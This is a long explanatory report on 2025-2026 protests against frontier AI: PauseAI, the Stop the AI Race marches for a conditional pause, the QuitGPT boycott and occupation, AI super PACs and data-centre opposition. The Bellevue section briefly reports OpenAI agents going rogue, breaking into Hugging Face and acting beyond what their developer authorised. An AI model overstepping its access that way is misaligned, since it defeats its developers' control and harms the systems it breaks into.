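PauseAI's largest event in Belgium was a conference rather than a protest. In February 2026 the group trained volunteers in Brussels for two days and then held a public meeting in the European Parliament. Brando Benifei, a lead author of the EU's AI Act, told the meeting that regulators could extend the Act's code of practice to models that companies use only internally. That would matter to people who worry about AI systems building better ones, because a company could do much of that work before releasing anything. Several participants later met their members of the European Parliament.

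After attending the London conference in June 2025, PauseAI volunteers in Germany organised a petition that 150 professors signed. The group also protested in Berlin in September 2026, and further actions followed in Berlin and Paris on 14 November. It is unclear how many people took part in the September protests.

The best-known recent incident in the Netherlands was an attack on a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at it. They call the activists "anti-AI" but do not name a group, so their account gives no basis for attributing the attack to PauseAI. Poland appears to have had very little organised protest against frontier AI, although a Polish activist attended ATR's summer camp in 2025 and wrote about it for the group's website.

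## The San Francisco marches for a conditional pause

In March 2026 Michaël Trazzi took the demand from his London fast to San Francisco. His campaign, Stop the AI Race, marched past the offices of leading AI companies on 21 March and 11 July, and held a smaller march during a technology conference on 17 September. Its only demand is that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly promise to pause work on more capable models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

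### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Trazzi announced the first march as a response to Anthropic, which had just removed a promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The original 2023 version defined capability levels and the safety measures each required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

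Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, says that Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development only if it had a significant lead over them. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

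Anthropic's main reason was competition. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. This is an argument against pausing alone, not against promising to pause if others do. If competition is what keeps Anthropic from pausing, Amodei should be willing to say that he would pause if its rivals did.

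However, Trazzi's demand would not restore Anthropic's old pledge, which required the company to stop if it could no longer make its own models safe, whatever its rivals were doing. Under a conditional pause, a single major lab that refused to stop would release all the others from their promises, however dangerous their models had become.

### The march of 21 March

The marchers met at noon outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street, then walked south to OpenAI in Mission Bay and west to xAI's office in the Mission District. The speakers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley; and David Krueger, the AI researcher who later supported Wynd Kaufmyn at her trial. PauseAI, QuitGPT and a group called Humans First had agreed to send people.

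Trazzi expected about 140 marchers and afterwards claimed nearly 200. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a report by the television station ABC7, mentions only "dozens" outside Anthropic. Both figures could be right if more people joined along the way, but nobody independent of the campaign seems to have confirmed the higher one. Even 200 would have been fewer than the 300 or so who had marched in London three weeks earlier.

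### The march of 11 July

The campaign planned its second march for 27 June, then moved it to 11 July and advertised it as "The AI Protest", with a coalition of 13 groups. This time the marchers started at OpenAI and went on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Trazzi had expected about 200 people. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The San Francisco Chronicle reported more than 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Financial Express (2026), an Indian newspaper, gave the highest figure, about 400, but didn't say who made the count. The Chronicle's figure is the safest, since the paper interviewed people at the march and Sloan's impression fits it. The protest was probably somewhat larger than the one in March, but it may not have been twice as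 large.

Many of the new marchers had come for other reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quoted in his announcement, expected about half the crowd to come from "random anti-data-center-type groups" and the rest to be people already worried about AI safety. Marchers complained about rents, job cuts and environmental damage as well as extinction. A conditional pause would do little about most of these complaints, because companies could keep selling their existing models and the data centres that run them would stay open. Researchers would move to safety work and to AI tools for narrower purposes.

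Trazzi had meant the demand for a conditional pause to be easy for a chief executive to accept, but in July he led profane chants against Sam Altman and Amodei. An angry crowd may put more pressure on a company, but it also makes agreeing look more like a defeat.

Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher and student at Johns Hopkins University, told the Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough. She hoped they would lead people to contact their elected representatives, who could regulate companies that would not make the promise voluntarily.

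### The promise as a game

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each can pause or race. The table gives both companies' scores for each outcome, with A's first. The numbers are made up, and only their order and relative sizes matter. The two versions differ only in how much a company gains by racing while the other pauses.

| What the companies do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
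|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A pauses, B races | 0, 3 | 0, 6 |
| A races, B pauses | 3, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, a company that races alone wins customers but still risks losing control of its own AI. It scores 3, less than the 4 it would get if both paused. Each company therefore wants to pause if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race.

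A promise can solve this problem if people believe it. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, A's average score is 4*p* if it pauses and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. B's promise only has to raise A's confidence above that level for A to have no reason to cheat.

A conditional pause becomes harder to coordinate with more companies. Suppose there are five, and a pause fails if any one of them races. If company A is 90% sure that each of the other four will pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four pause is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. That is just below the two-thirds chance A needs to pause, so A would race even though it trusted each rival and all five would prefer to stop.

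In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that races while its rival pauses scores 6. A company might value racing alone that highly if it thought the danger was small, or that the first to build a very powerful system would dominate the market for good. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, scoring 6 instead of 4 if the rival pauses and 2 instead of 0 if it races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. Promising to pause doesn't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still does better by breaking its own.

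Enforcement can change this if the expected penalty is greater than the 2 points a company gains by cheating. If the fine were 4 points, for example, inspectors would need a better than even chance of catching the company.

The condition in Trazzi's demand also provides some enforcement, since each company could resume work if a rival broke the agreement. Suppose the scores are monthly and A cheats from the first day of a year-long pause. Compared with an honest pause, A gains 2 points a month until B notices and starts racing too, then loses 2 points a month. A comes out ahead only if B takes more than six months to notice, so quick detection could deter cheating without fines.

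But that calculation assumes A's secret lead is worth nothing once B resumes. Many of the marchers believe that AI will soon do much of the work of building better AI. If they are right, a head start of a few months could outweigh everything A loses afterwards, and B's threat to resume would deter A much less.

Stop the AI Race mostly assumes that the companies are in the assurance game. In its invitation to the March protest, Stop The AI Race (2026) wrote that very few people favour the race and that slowing down requires "coordination, not unilateral action". Trazzi told the July marchers that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". He told ABC7 that he thought "we can enforce" the conditional pause once everyone had agreed to it. In the invitation, the group also called for independent auditors, a sensible precaution in case some companies would rather win the race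 than pause together.

Outsiders often describe the situation as the harder game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. That is true in both games, since a company that pauses alone scores 0 in each. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were certain that everyone else had stopped, and no company has faced that choice. Companies may also differ on this, and a single company that scores racing alone at 6 is enough to make the pause fail.

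Even in the assurance game, the promise alone is not enough to start a pause. If every chief executive says, "I will stop when the others stop," they can all keep their word by carrying on. Someone would have to set a date for everyone to stop. US antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they make, so the companies would probably want the government's approval first.

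### What "credibly" would require

The campaign has not settled which companies count as major labs. Its March invitation referred to "every other lab in the world" in one place and every "major" lab in another. In July, Trazzi asked companies to stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" did. Marchers have visited Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, but not Meta.

A longer list gives more companies the power to block the pause by refusing, but a shorter one leaves out companies that could catch up. In January 2026 Hassabis estimated that the leading Chinese companies were perhaps only six months behind, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview. If he was right, a pause that covered only the American companies and DeepMind might last about six months before the others caught up and the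 paused companies wanted to resume.

The companies would also have to agree on what to stop. Auditors could check fairly easily that a company had released no new model, but the demand covers development, which mostly happens in private. A company can improve an existing model by training it further on particular tasks, connecting it to better tools, or letting it spend longer on each answer. Staff could also keep developing better training methods on paper and use them all as soon as the pause ended.

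Trazzi has proposed limiting the computing power that companies use for training. Auditors could check this physically, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months, and both are hard to hide. A numerical limit would also be clearer than a ban on "more powerful" models, since a company may not know how powerful a model is until it has trained it.

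The limit has several weaknesses:

- Training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could use the same amount of computing after two years to train a model that would once have needed eight times as much.
- Companies would still need large numbers of chips to run existing models for customers. The same chips can train a new model, so an auditor who sees a busy data centre would also have to find out what the chips are doing.
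- A company could divide its training into several runs that each stay under the limit, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The rules would have to count related runs together.
- A limit on training does not cover the computing a model uses when it answers questions, and companies have found that more of this also improves results.

Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up with better methods, and inspect records of what each large group of chips was doing. But a chief executive could not arrange this with a public statement, because it would need inspectors with access to competitors' data centres, and probably governments to give them that access. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed checks that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

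A promise to pause made before such checks exist could still be useful, because it would show governments that the companies would accept verification. But a company that expected nobody to build a verification system could make the promise and never have to pause.

### What the companies have said

The companies had not responded directly to the campaign's demand by July, according to Financial Express. Hassabis came closest in January, in a Bloomberg interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Asked about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so." He also called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment", Stellar Moments reports.

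Hassabis gave a similar answer in a public session with Amodei that week. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace" so that society could get things right, but that this would require coordination. Stop the AI Race told its supporters that he had "taken the first step". That seems fair if it isn't read as a commitment, since he had given an opinion in an interview without specifying what DeepMind would stop, who would check or which rivals had to join. The campaign returned in July to ask him again.

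Amodei said in the same session that he wished there were five to ten years before AI could match people at everything. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, suggested he could just slow down, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

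Amodei was in effect describing both games. He thought he and Hassabis could trust each other enough to slow down, but expected a Chinese competitor to take advantage. He preferred to weaken that competitor, whereas Trazzi wants it to join the pause. Restricting chips might give American companies more time, but would also give China less reason to cooperate with them.

By July, Anthropic had come close to the campaign's wording. Sloan quotes a post in which the company's Anthropic Institute said that if there were systems to verify a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The institute also promised to research such systems. Trazzi objected that an expectation is not a commitment. He is right that Anthropic left itself a way out, and its decision in February to drop a firmer pledge is a good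 reason to care about the difference. But the institute's insistence on verification is hard to fault, since the campaign also asks for auditors.

OpenAI had offered less. In an early notice for the second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) pointed to a commitment in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing if another lab was closer to AGI. The commitment covers only a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously, and OpenAI would then help that project finish. That would leave fewer competitors, but AGI might arrive just as soon. Altman said at the end of July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, and by mid-September both he and Amodei were publicly calling for governments to help set the pace.

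### The rally at Dreamforce

Stop the AI Race quickly organised its third protest around those statements. On the morning of Thursday 17 September, marchers went from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall. It was the last day of Dreamforce, a conference held next to Anthropic's building. The conference had brought about 43,000 people to the city, and its speakers included Altman and Amodei.

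The protest was much smaller than the earlier marches. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, a report for the television station KTVU, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens". Trazzi had posted his announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum only two days earlier, and many supporters would have been at work. The turnout suggests that few people would come at short notice, even in a week when AI safety was in the news, but it does not show that the campaign had lost support since July.

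The marchers wanted Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco. Trazzi reasoned that the companies had asked the federal government to act and it had not done so. The request made more sense as a way to embarrass the federal government than as a policy. It left out the condition that had made his original demand attractive. A pause in one city would have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic while Google, Meta and xAI continued elsewhere, the outcome Anthropic had warned about in February. The city also probably could not have enforced a pause, since the companies train their models in data centres far from San Francisco.

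### Why the marches address employees

Africanews reports that the September marchers also called on OpenAI and Anthropic staff to quit and push for internationally agreed limits. Trazzi asked employees to join the march to City Hall. The routes were partly meant to reach employees, though two of the three marches took place on a Saturday, when few would have been at work.

Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and a company that lost many of them would struggle to replace them quickly. They can also question a chief executive in a staff meeting, which outside protesters cannot do. Some already sympathise. People who work in AI joined the July march, and that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development.

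An employee considering quitting faces much the same problem as a company considering a pause. If she leaves alone, she gives up her salary and influence, and someone else takes over her work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online, applies the conditional promise to individuals. Researchers would pledge to make a sacrifice, such as refusing to work on anything except safety, once enough colleagues had pledged the same. A website would confirm where they worked but keep their names secret until the pledges reached the required number. Until then it would publish only totals for each company, without naming the companies.

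This solves one difficulty that Trazzi's demand leaves open, because everyone knows to start once the required number is reached. It also lets a researcher show support without risking her job before others are ready to act. However, people might still back out, and employers might target the website to find out who had signed.

Asking employees to resign could also backfire. Those who leave over safety are likely to be the ones who care about it most, and they would leave behind a staff less likely to object. Employees who jointly refused to do certain work would instead stay at the company, where they could also notice if it broke a promise to pause.

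## QuitGPT and the occupation of OpenAI's Washington office

QuitGPT is a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's part in American politics. Its organisers want the company's executives to stop giving money to Donald Trump and to groups that oppose AI regulation. They claim millions of supporters, far more than any group that marches against frontier AI, but few attend protests. About 50 people came to QuitGPT's best-known rally, outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March 2026. In August, QuitGPT and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, and police arrested 13 people.

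### How the boycott began

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, provided the idea. He was angry about Trump's immigration policies after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse, and looked for a way to get the president's attention. Fortune (2026) reports that he settled on the technology executives who often appear at the White House. His campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, urged people to cancel subscriptions to services from these executives' companies.

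Galloway argued in a viral video that a fall in ChatGPT's subscriber numbers could unsettle the stock market, and that the threat of a downturn might sway Trump. Dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties took up the idea and launched QuitGPT in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some had organised climate protests before. QuitGPT's organisers say Galloway later narrowed his campaign to ChatGPT, partly because of theirs.

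Galloway's plan depended on several uncertain steps. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so losing subscribers could affect the market only indirectly, for example through the companies that sell it chips and computing power. Trump would then have to respond to falling share prices by changing his policies, when he could blame the boycotters instead.

The young organisers had a more direct grievance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated to MAGA Inc., and their donations made up almost a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of 2025. QuitGPT calls OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors", but explains on its website that this refers to the fund's most recent filing. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com gave more over the whole of 2025. The Brockmans gave the money personally, not through OpenAI.

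QuitGPT's organisers chose ChatGPT because it was the biggest chatbot and seemed vulnerable. OpenAI was losing money and market share, and many of its users were young, progressive and unaware of the alternatives. The campaign's website says Elon Musk's AI company is "way worse" than OpenAI but that hardly anyone uses its chatbot, Grok.

In February QuitGPT promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's main political fund. After OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, the organisers also demanded that it refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They set out these terms in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information. They also said, "we are not an anti-AI movement."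 OpenAI could meet all of these demands without slowing its development of more powerful models.

### Pledges, shares and cancellations

QuitGPT's count of its supporters grew very quickly, and what it counted was not always the same:

- By 12 February more than 17,000 people had signed up on the website, which asked whether they had cancelled a subscription or would stop using ChatGPT.
- The total for February was 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026).
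- On 1 March OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, put the number at more than 1.5 million.
- About a week later, the campaign claimed 2.5 million people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).
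- By April it claimed more than four million, and in the Psst.org interview four and a half million.

Most of the four million people in QuitGPT's total may never have stopped using ChatGPT. In February, a note on the campaign's website defined taking action as having shared the campaign on social media or joined it online. In June, Tom's Guide reported, the site based its total on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data", so someone who signed the petition, shared two posts and deleted the app could be counted several times. The New Arab described the four million as petition signatures, probably by mistake.

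The claims about cancelled subscriptions are also inconsistent. In March the website said that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. The organisers later told Psst.org that they had directly caused an estimated 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify this figure, and the organisers did not explain how they estimated it.

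If the lower figure is right, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, since a standard subscription cost $20 a month. That is less than half a percent of its annual revenue of well over $10 billion. The organisers also say they reduced OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion, but its shares were not publicly traded, so no share price could show such a fall. The organisers may have multiplied the lost $48 million by about 31, on the assumption that investors valued OpenAI at that multiple of its revenue.

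### The Pentagon contract

The boycott became much better known because of a dispute that did not involve QuitGPT. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models in more ways than its contract allowed. Dario Amodei refused. He said the new terms could allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without human oversight. He argued that some of these uses could undermine democratic values and some were beyond what current AI could do "safely and reliably". The administration would not give Anthropic the guarantees it wanted, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

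Late on Friday 27 February, OpenAI announced its own contract to supply AI for the department's classified systems. Sam Altman said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI also said the contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons. But human responsibility is a weaker safeguard than human control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

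Altman took questions on X the next day and admitted that the deal was "rushed". On the evening of Monday 2 March, he called it "sloppy and opportunistic" and announced changes, according to Farrell's report for the radio station KALW, *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026). The main change was an explicit ban on using OpenAI's systems to spy on US citizens. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported that Altman also thought the government should reverse its "very bad decision" to exclude Anthropic.

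It is less clear whether anything changed on weapons. Farrell lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among Altman's assurances, but Futurism reports that his Monday statement did not mention autonomous weapons. Altman may only have been repeating what OpenAI said the original contract contained. He had also said on Friday that the contract already banned surveillance, so the surveillance amendment either filled gaps in the first wording or mostly restated it to calm people down.

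QuitGPT's rally ran from 4 to 6 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March. Futurism put the crowd at "some fifty". Local News Matters (2026) reported that strong winds blew signs away and that protesters chalked slogans such as "No killer robots" on the pavement while security guards kept them off OpenAI's property. Niki Dupuis, a San Francisco resident at the rally, was not yet confident that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's. Other protesters came out of concern about water, electricity bills and AI's effect on art and journalism.

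### What made Altman change the contract

The rally cannot have caused the changes, because Altman had announced them the evening before. He might have known the rally was planned, but a company of OpenAI's size is very unlikely to renegotiate a military contract to avoid a two-hour picket by 50 people.

Public anger probably played a large part. Altman had spent Saturday answering complaints, and OpenAI could see customers leaving. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday. From Saturday until Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. One-star reviews also rose sharply, with more than 5,000 on Monday.

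These figures are much better evidence than the campaign's own totals. They show a sharp reaction over a few days, but not how many people left for good. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser. QuitGPT's organisers have also exaggerated the rise, telling Psst.org it was "almost 600%".

Total use of ChatGPT fell much less. The app's US users dropped by 13% on the Saturday, but weekend use is probably lower anyway, and the number was only about 2% lower than in the previous week. Lee also reports a 17% fall in US visits to the ChatGPT website, but that compares a Sunday with a Monday. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on 2 March. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

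OpenAI also faced pressure from staff. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and on "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Skilled researchers are harder to replace than subscribers, so Altman may have worried more about the letter than about the uninstalls, but the available evidence doesn't show which influenced him more.

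QuitGPT's share of the credit is uncertain. It had spent a month telling people how to leave ChatGPT and what to use instead, so anyone who was angry on 28 February could easily find instructions and a slogan. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was national news without the campaign's help. Claude's US downloads had already jumped by 37% on the Friday, before most people could have reacted to OpenAI's contract. Many of the new users may have wanted to reward Anthropic without ever having heard of QuitGPT.

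One of the campaign's spokespeople told The New Arab in April that it was "not possible to say exactly" whether the movement had played a part in the uninstalls, though the rise seemed "very significant". In the Psst.org interview, however, the organisers listed the uninstalls and Altman's admission of a mistake among their achievements.

### Whether a boycott can hurt OpenAI

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, made the best-known case for the boycott in the Irish Examiner article *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He argues that boycotts succeed when they have a single clear target and are easy to join, and gives as examples the boycotts of Nestlé from 1977 and of Bud Light in 2023. He says ChatGPT is easier to quit than Amazon because cancelling takes ten seconds and the alternatives are just as good.

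Both examples support part of his argument. Bud Light lost its place as the best-selling beer in the United States within months, which shows how quickly customers can leave when a similar product is easy to find. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow international rules on marketing baby milk, but only after seven years of boycott. QuitGPT wants a change in behaviour, as the Nestlé campaigners did, so it would have to keep people away from ChatGPT long after news coverage faded. The ease of leaving ChatGPT helps the campaign less because users can return just as easily.

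MediaPost's columnist was more sceptical, arguing that most consumers don't understand what they are buying when they use AI and have no alternative to switch to. That seems too pessimistic about the alternatives, since Claude and Gemini do most of what ChatGPT does. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, took a middle position, telling MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but that enough of them can pressure it.

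Another difficulty for the campaign is that most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions when they leave. It does lose people who might later have subscribed or seen advertisements, and a shrinking audience would worry investors, especially if OpenAI goes public. But even if all 4.5 million QuitGPT supporters had quit, ChatGPT would have lost about half a percent of its roughly 900 million weekly users.

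Universities may be a better target than individual subscribers. An organiser in Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university there to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions. Students can also lobby the committee that makes a university's decision, and a university is less likely than a single user to resubscribe a month later. QuitGPT says it also has organisers at several American universities and a group of teenagers who want to set up clubs in Minnesota high schools.

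### The occupation of 10 August

By the summer, QuitGPT had moved from asking people to cancel subscriptions to helping students plan civil disobedience. On 10 August more than 30 students entered the lobby of the Gallup Building, a few streets from the White House. The building houses OpenAI's public-facing lobbying office, "The Workshop". The students had just attended a training session on campus organising run by the Sunrise Movement, QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America, according to Common Dreams (2026).

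The protesters unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs reading "OpenAI Bought My Senator". After two hours, at about 2:30 p.m., police arrested 13 of them and split the group between three police stations. The police incident report, which Wilkins obtained for *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026), gives the reason as "unlawful entry". The word "storming" in the headline suggests a more forceful protest than the article describes, and Common Dreams called the protest peaceful.

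The Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, not Stop AI, organised the occupation. Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI were in San Francisco. The students had prepared for arrest. Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said in the groups' joint statement, "My friends chose to risk arrest to bring the fight to OpenAI." More than half of the students avoided arrest, presumably because they left when police told them to or had planned to stay out of the way.

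It is unclear whether prosecutors charged the 13 people arrested, or how any cases ended. No news outlet appears to have reported a court date, plea or dismissal. Prosecutors sometimes drop minor cases against protesters. In Washington, unlawful entry carries a maximum of 180 days in jail and a $1,000 fine.

Sunrise had used this tactic successfully before. In November 2018 its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in Congress to demand a Green New Deal, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won her seat, joined them. The sit-in brought national attention to a little-known proposal. The students in the Gallup Building had no such ally, and Congress was in its August recess, so most of the politicians they wanted to influence were out of town.

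Because of the recess, the organisers had planned protests in more than 20 states that month, which were held under the slogan "Dump Big Tech". They wanted elected officials to refuse the industry's money. Gupta linked that money to jobs, clean drinking water and young people's loss of political power. Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's executive director, accused technology billionaires of paying "legalized bribes" to prevent regulation of unpopular data centres. Neither mentioned extinction or superintelligence in the published quotations.

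Some criticism of OpenAI's political spending relies on a doubtful sequence of events. Common Dreams suggests that OpenAI had already benefited from Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc., because it received a $200 million Pentagon contract afterward. But the Pentagon announced that contract in June 2025, and Farrell dates the gift to September. The gift might still have won goodwill for later decisions, such as the 2026 contract, but there is no direct evidence of that.

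### Leading the Future

The students' main example of the industry's money was Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. Super PACs grew out of two court decisions in 2010, including the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which allowed companies to spend directly on federal elections. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission and may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

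These rules make it hard for politicians to do what the "Dump Big Tech" campaign asks. A senator can refuse a cheque from an AI executive, but federal law already limits an individual's gift to a candidate to $3,500 per election. She cannot refuse millions of dollars of advertising by a super PAC, because she doesn't control it. At most, she can ask the group to stop and can promise to vote for regulation anyway, which would help the protesters more than a promise to refuse donations.

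Leading the Future wants Congress to replace state AI laws with national rules. It supports candidates in both parties who agree, according to Fox News. National rules need not be weak, but a federal law that overrides state laws would remove their protections even if it replaced them with very little. QuitGPT thinks Leading the Future wants a federal law in order to weaken regulation in this way.

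Leading the Future's clearest tie to OpenAI is Brockman, who was one of its main donors in 2025 along with his wife. NOTUS (2026) also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, but it does not list OpenAI itself. QuitGPT's website called OpenAI the "top spender" behind the super PAC. That claim confuses the company with its president and probably overstates even his share. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to the spending tracker Citation Needed.

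Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government found $50.8 million in their filings for 2025. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges, or money held by non-profits such as Build American AI, which do not have to name their donors.

At the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had $31.5 million left after giving $10 million each to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The best available figure for the whole network's spending on candidates is Citation Needed's count of $37.3 million across 239 items, mostly advertising. The count seems to cover most of the campaign before the elections on 3 November, since it includes a group that began running advertisements in mid-October. The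 total is less than a fifth of the $200 million that Common Dreams had reported as a projection in August, although it excludes any undisclosed spending by the non-profits.

Candidates backed by this money have not reliably won. Leading the Future claimed early successes in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. But according to a tracker by Guardrails Alliance (2026), a campaign group critical of the super PAC, Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois after AI groups spent $1.43 million to support him, while Melissa Bean won there with $1.14 million of their support. A super PAC can also improve its record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Axios reported in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

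Some AI money also supports regulation. By May, groups had spent $4.16 million in a New York City district to elect Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's law on frontier AI safety, and $2.86 million to defeat him. His supporters included Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Transformer classes as "pro-safety" and which belongs to a network that received $20 million from Anthropic. If politicians rejected all AI money, they would also reject help from companies and donors who want stricter rules. QuitGPT avoids this problem by aiming mainly at OpenAI, but its website recommends Claude as an alternative, and some of the money people pay for Claude may also fund election campaigns.

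### Rogue agents in Bellevue

Four days after the Washington arrests, on Friday 14 August, protesters entered the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. They wore hot pink vests labelled "AI agent", carried balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) described the protest as the local stop of a national campaign against AI expansion. The campaign was probably "Dump Big Tech", given the date and the target.

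Troublemakers Community, a Seattle-area climate group that uses direct action, supplied a photograph of the protest and probably helped organise it. There is no firm evidence that QuitGPT helped organise it.

The costumes referred to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face the previous month. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and a rogue agent does things its developer did not authorise. The joke added the fear of losing control of AI to a campaign that had mostly been about money and power. It also needed less explanation than a warning about superintelligence, because people had just read about agents escaping their developer's control.

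In October another crowd gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to demand a freeze on rapid AI development and new laws from Congress. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes it as part of a nationwide protest. QuitGPT had rallied there in March, but a freeze goes well beyond its demands, and it is not clear who organised the October protest.

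## Local opposition to data centres

Opposition to data centres is much more widespread than opposition to the companies that train frontier AI in them. Over one weekend in July 2026, protesters held 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 US states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). That November, voters backed new limits in 40 of 41 local ballots. Most objectors worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and few mention superintelligence.

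### What residents can refuse

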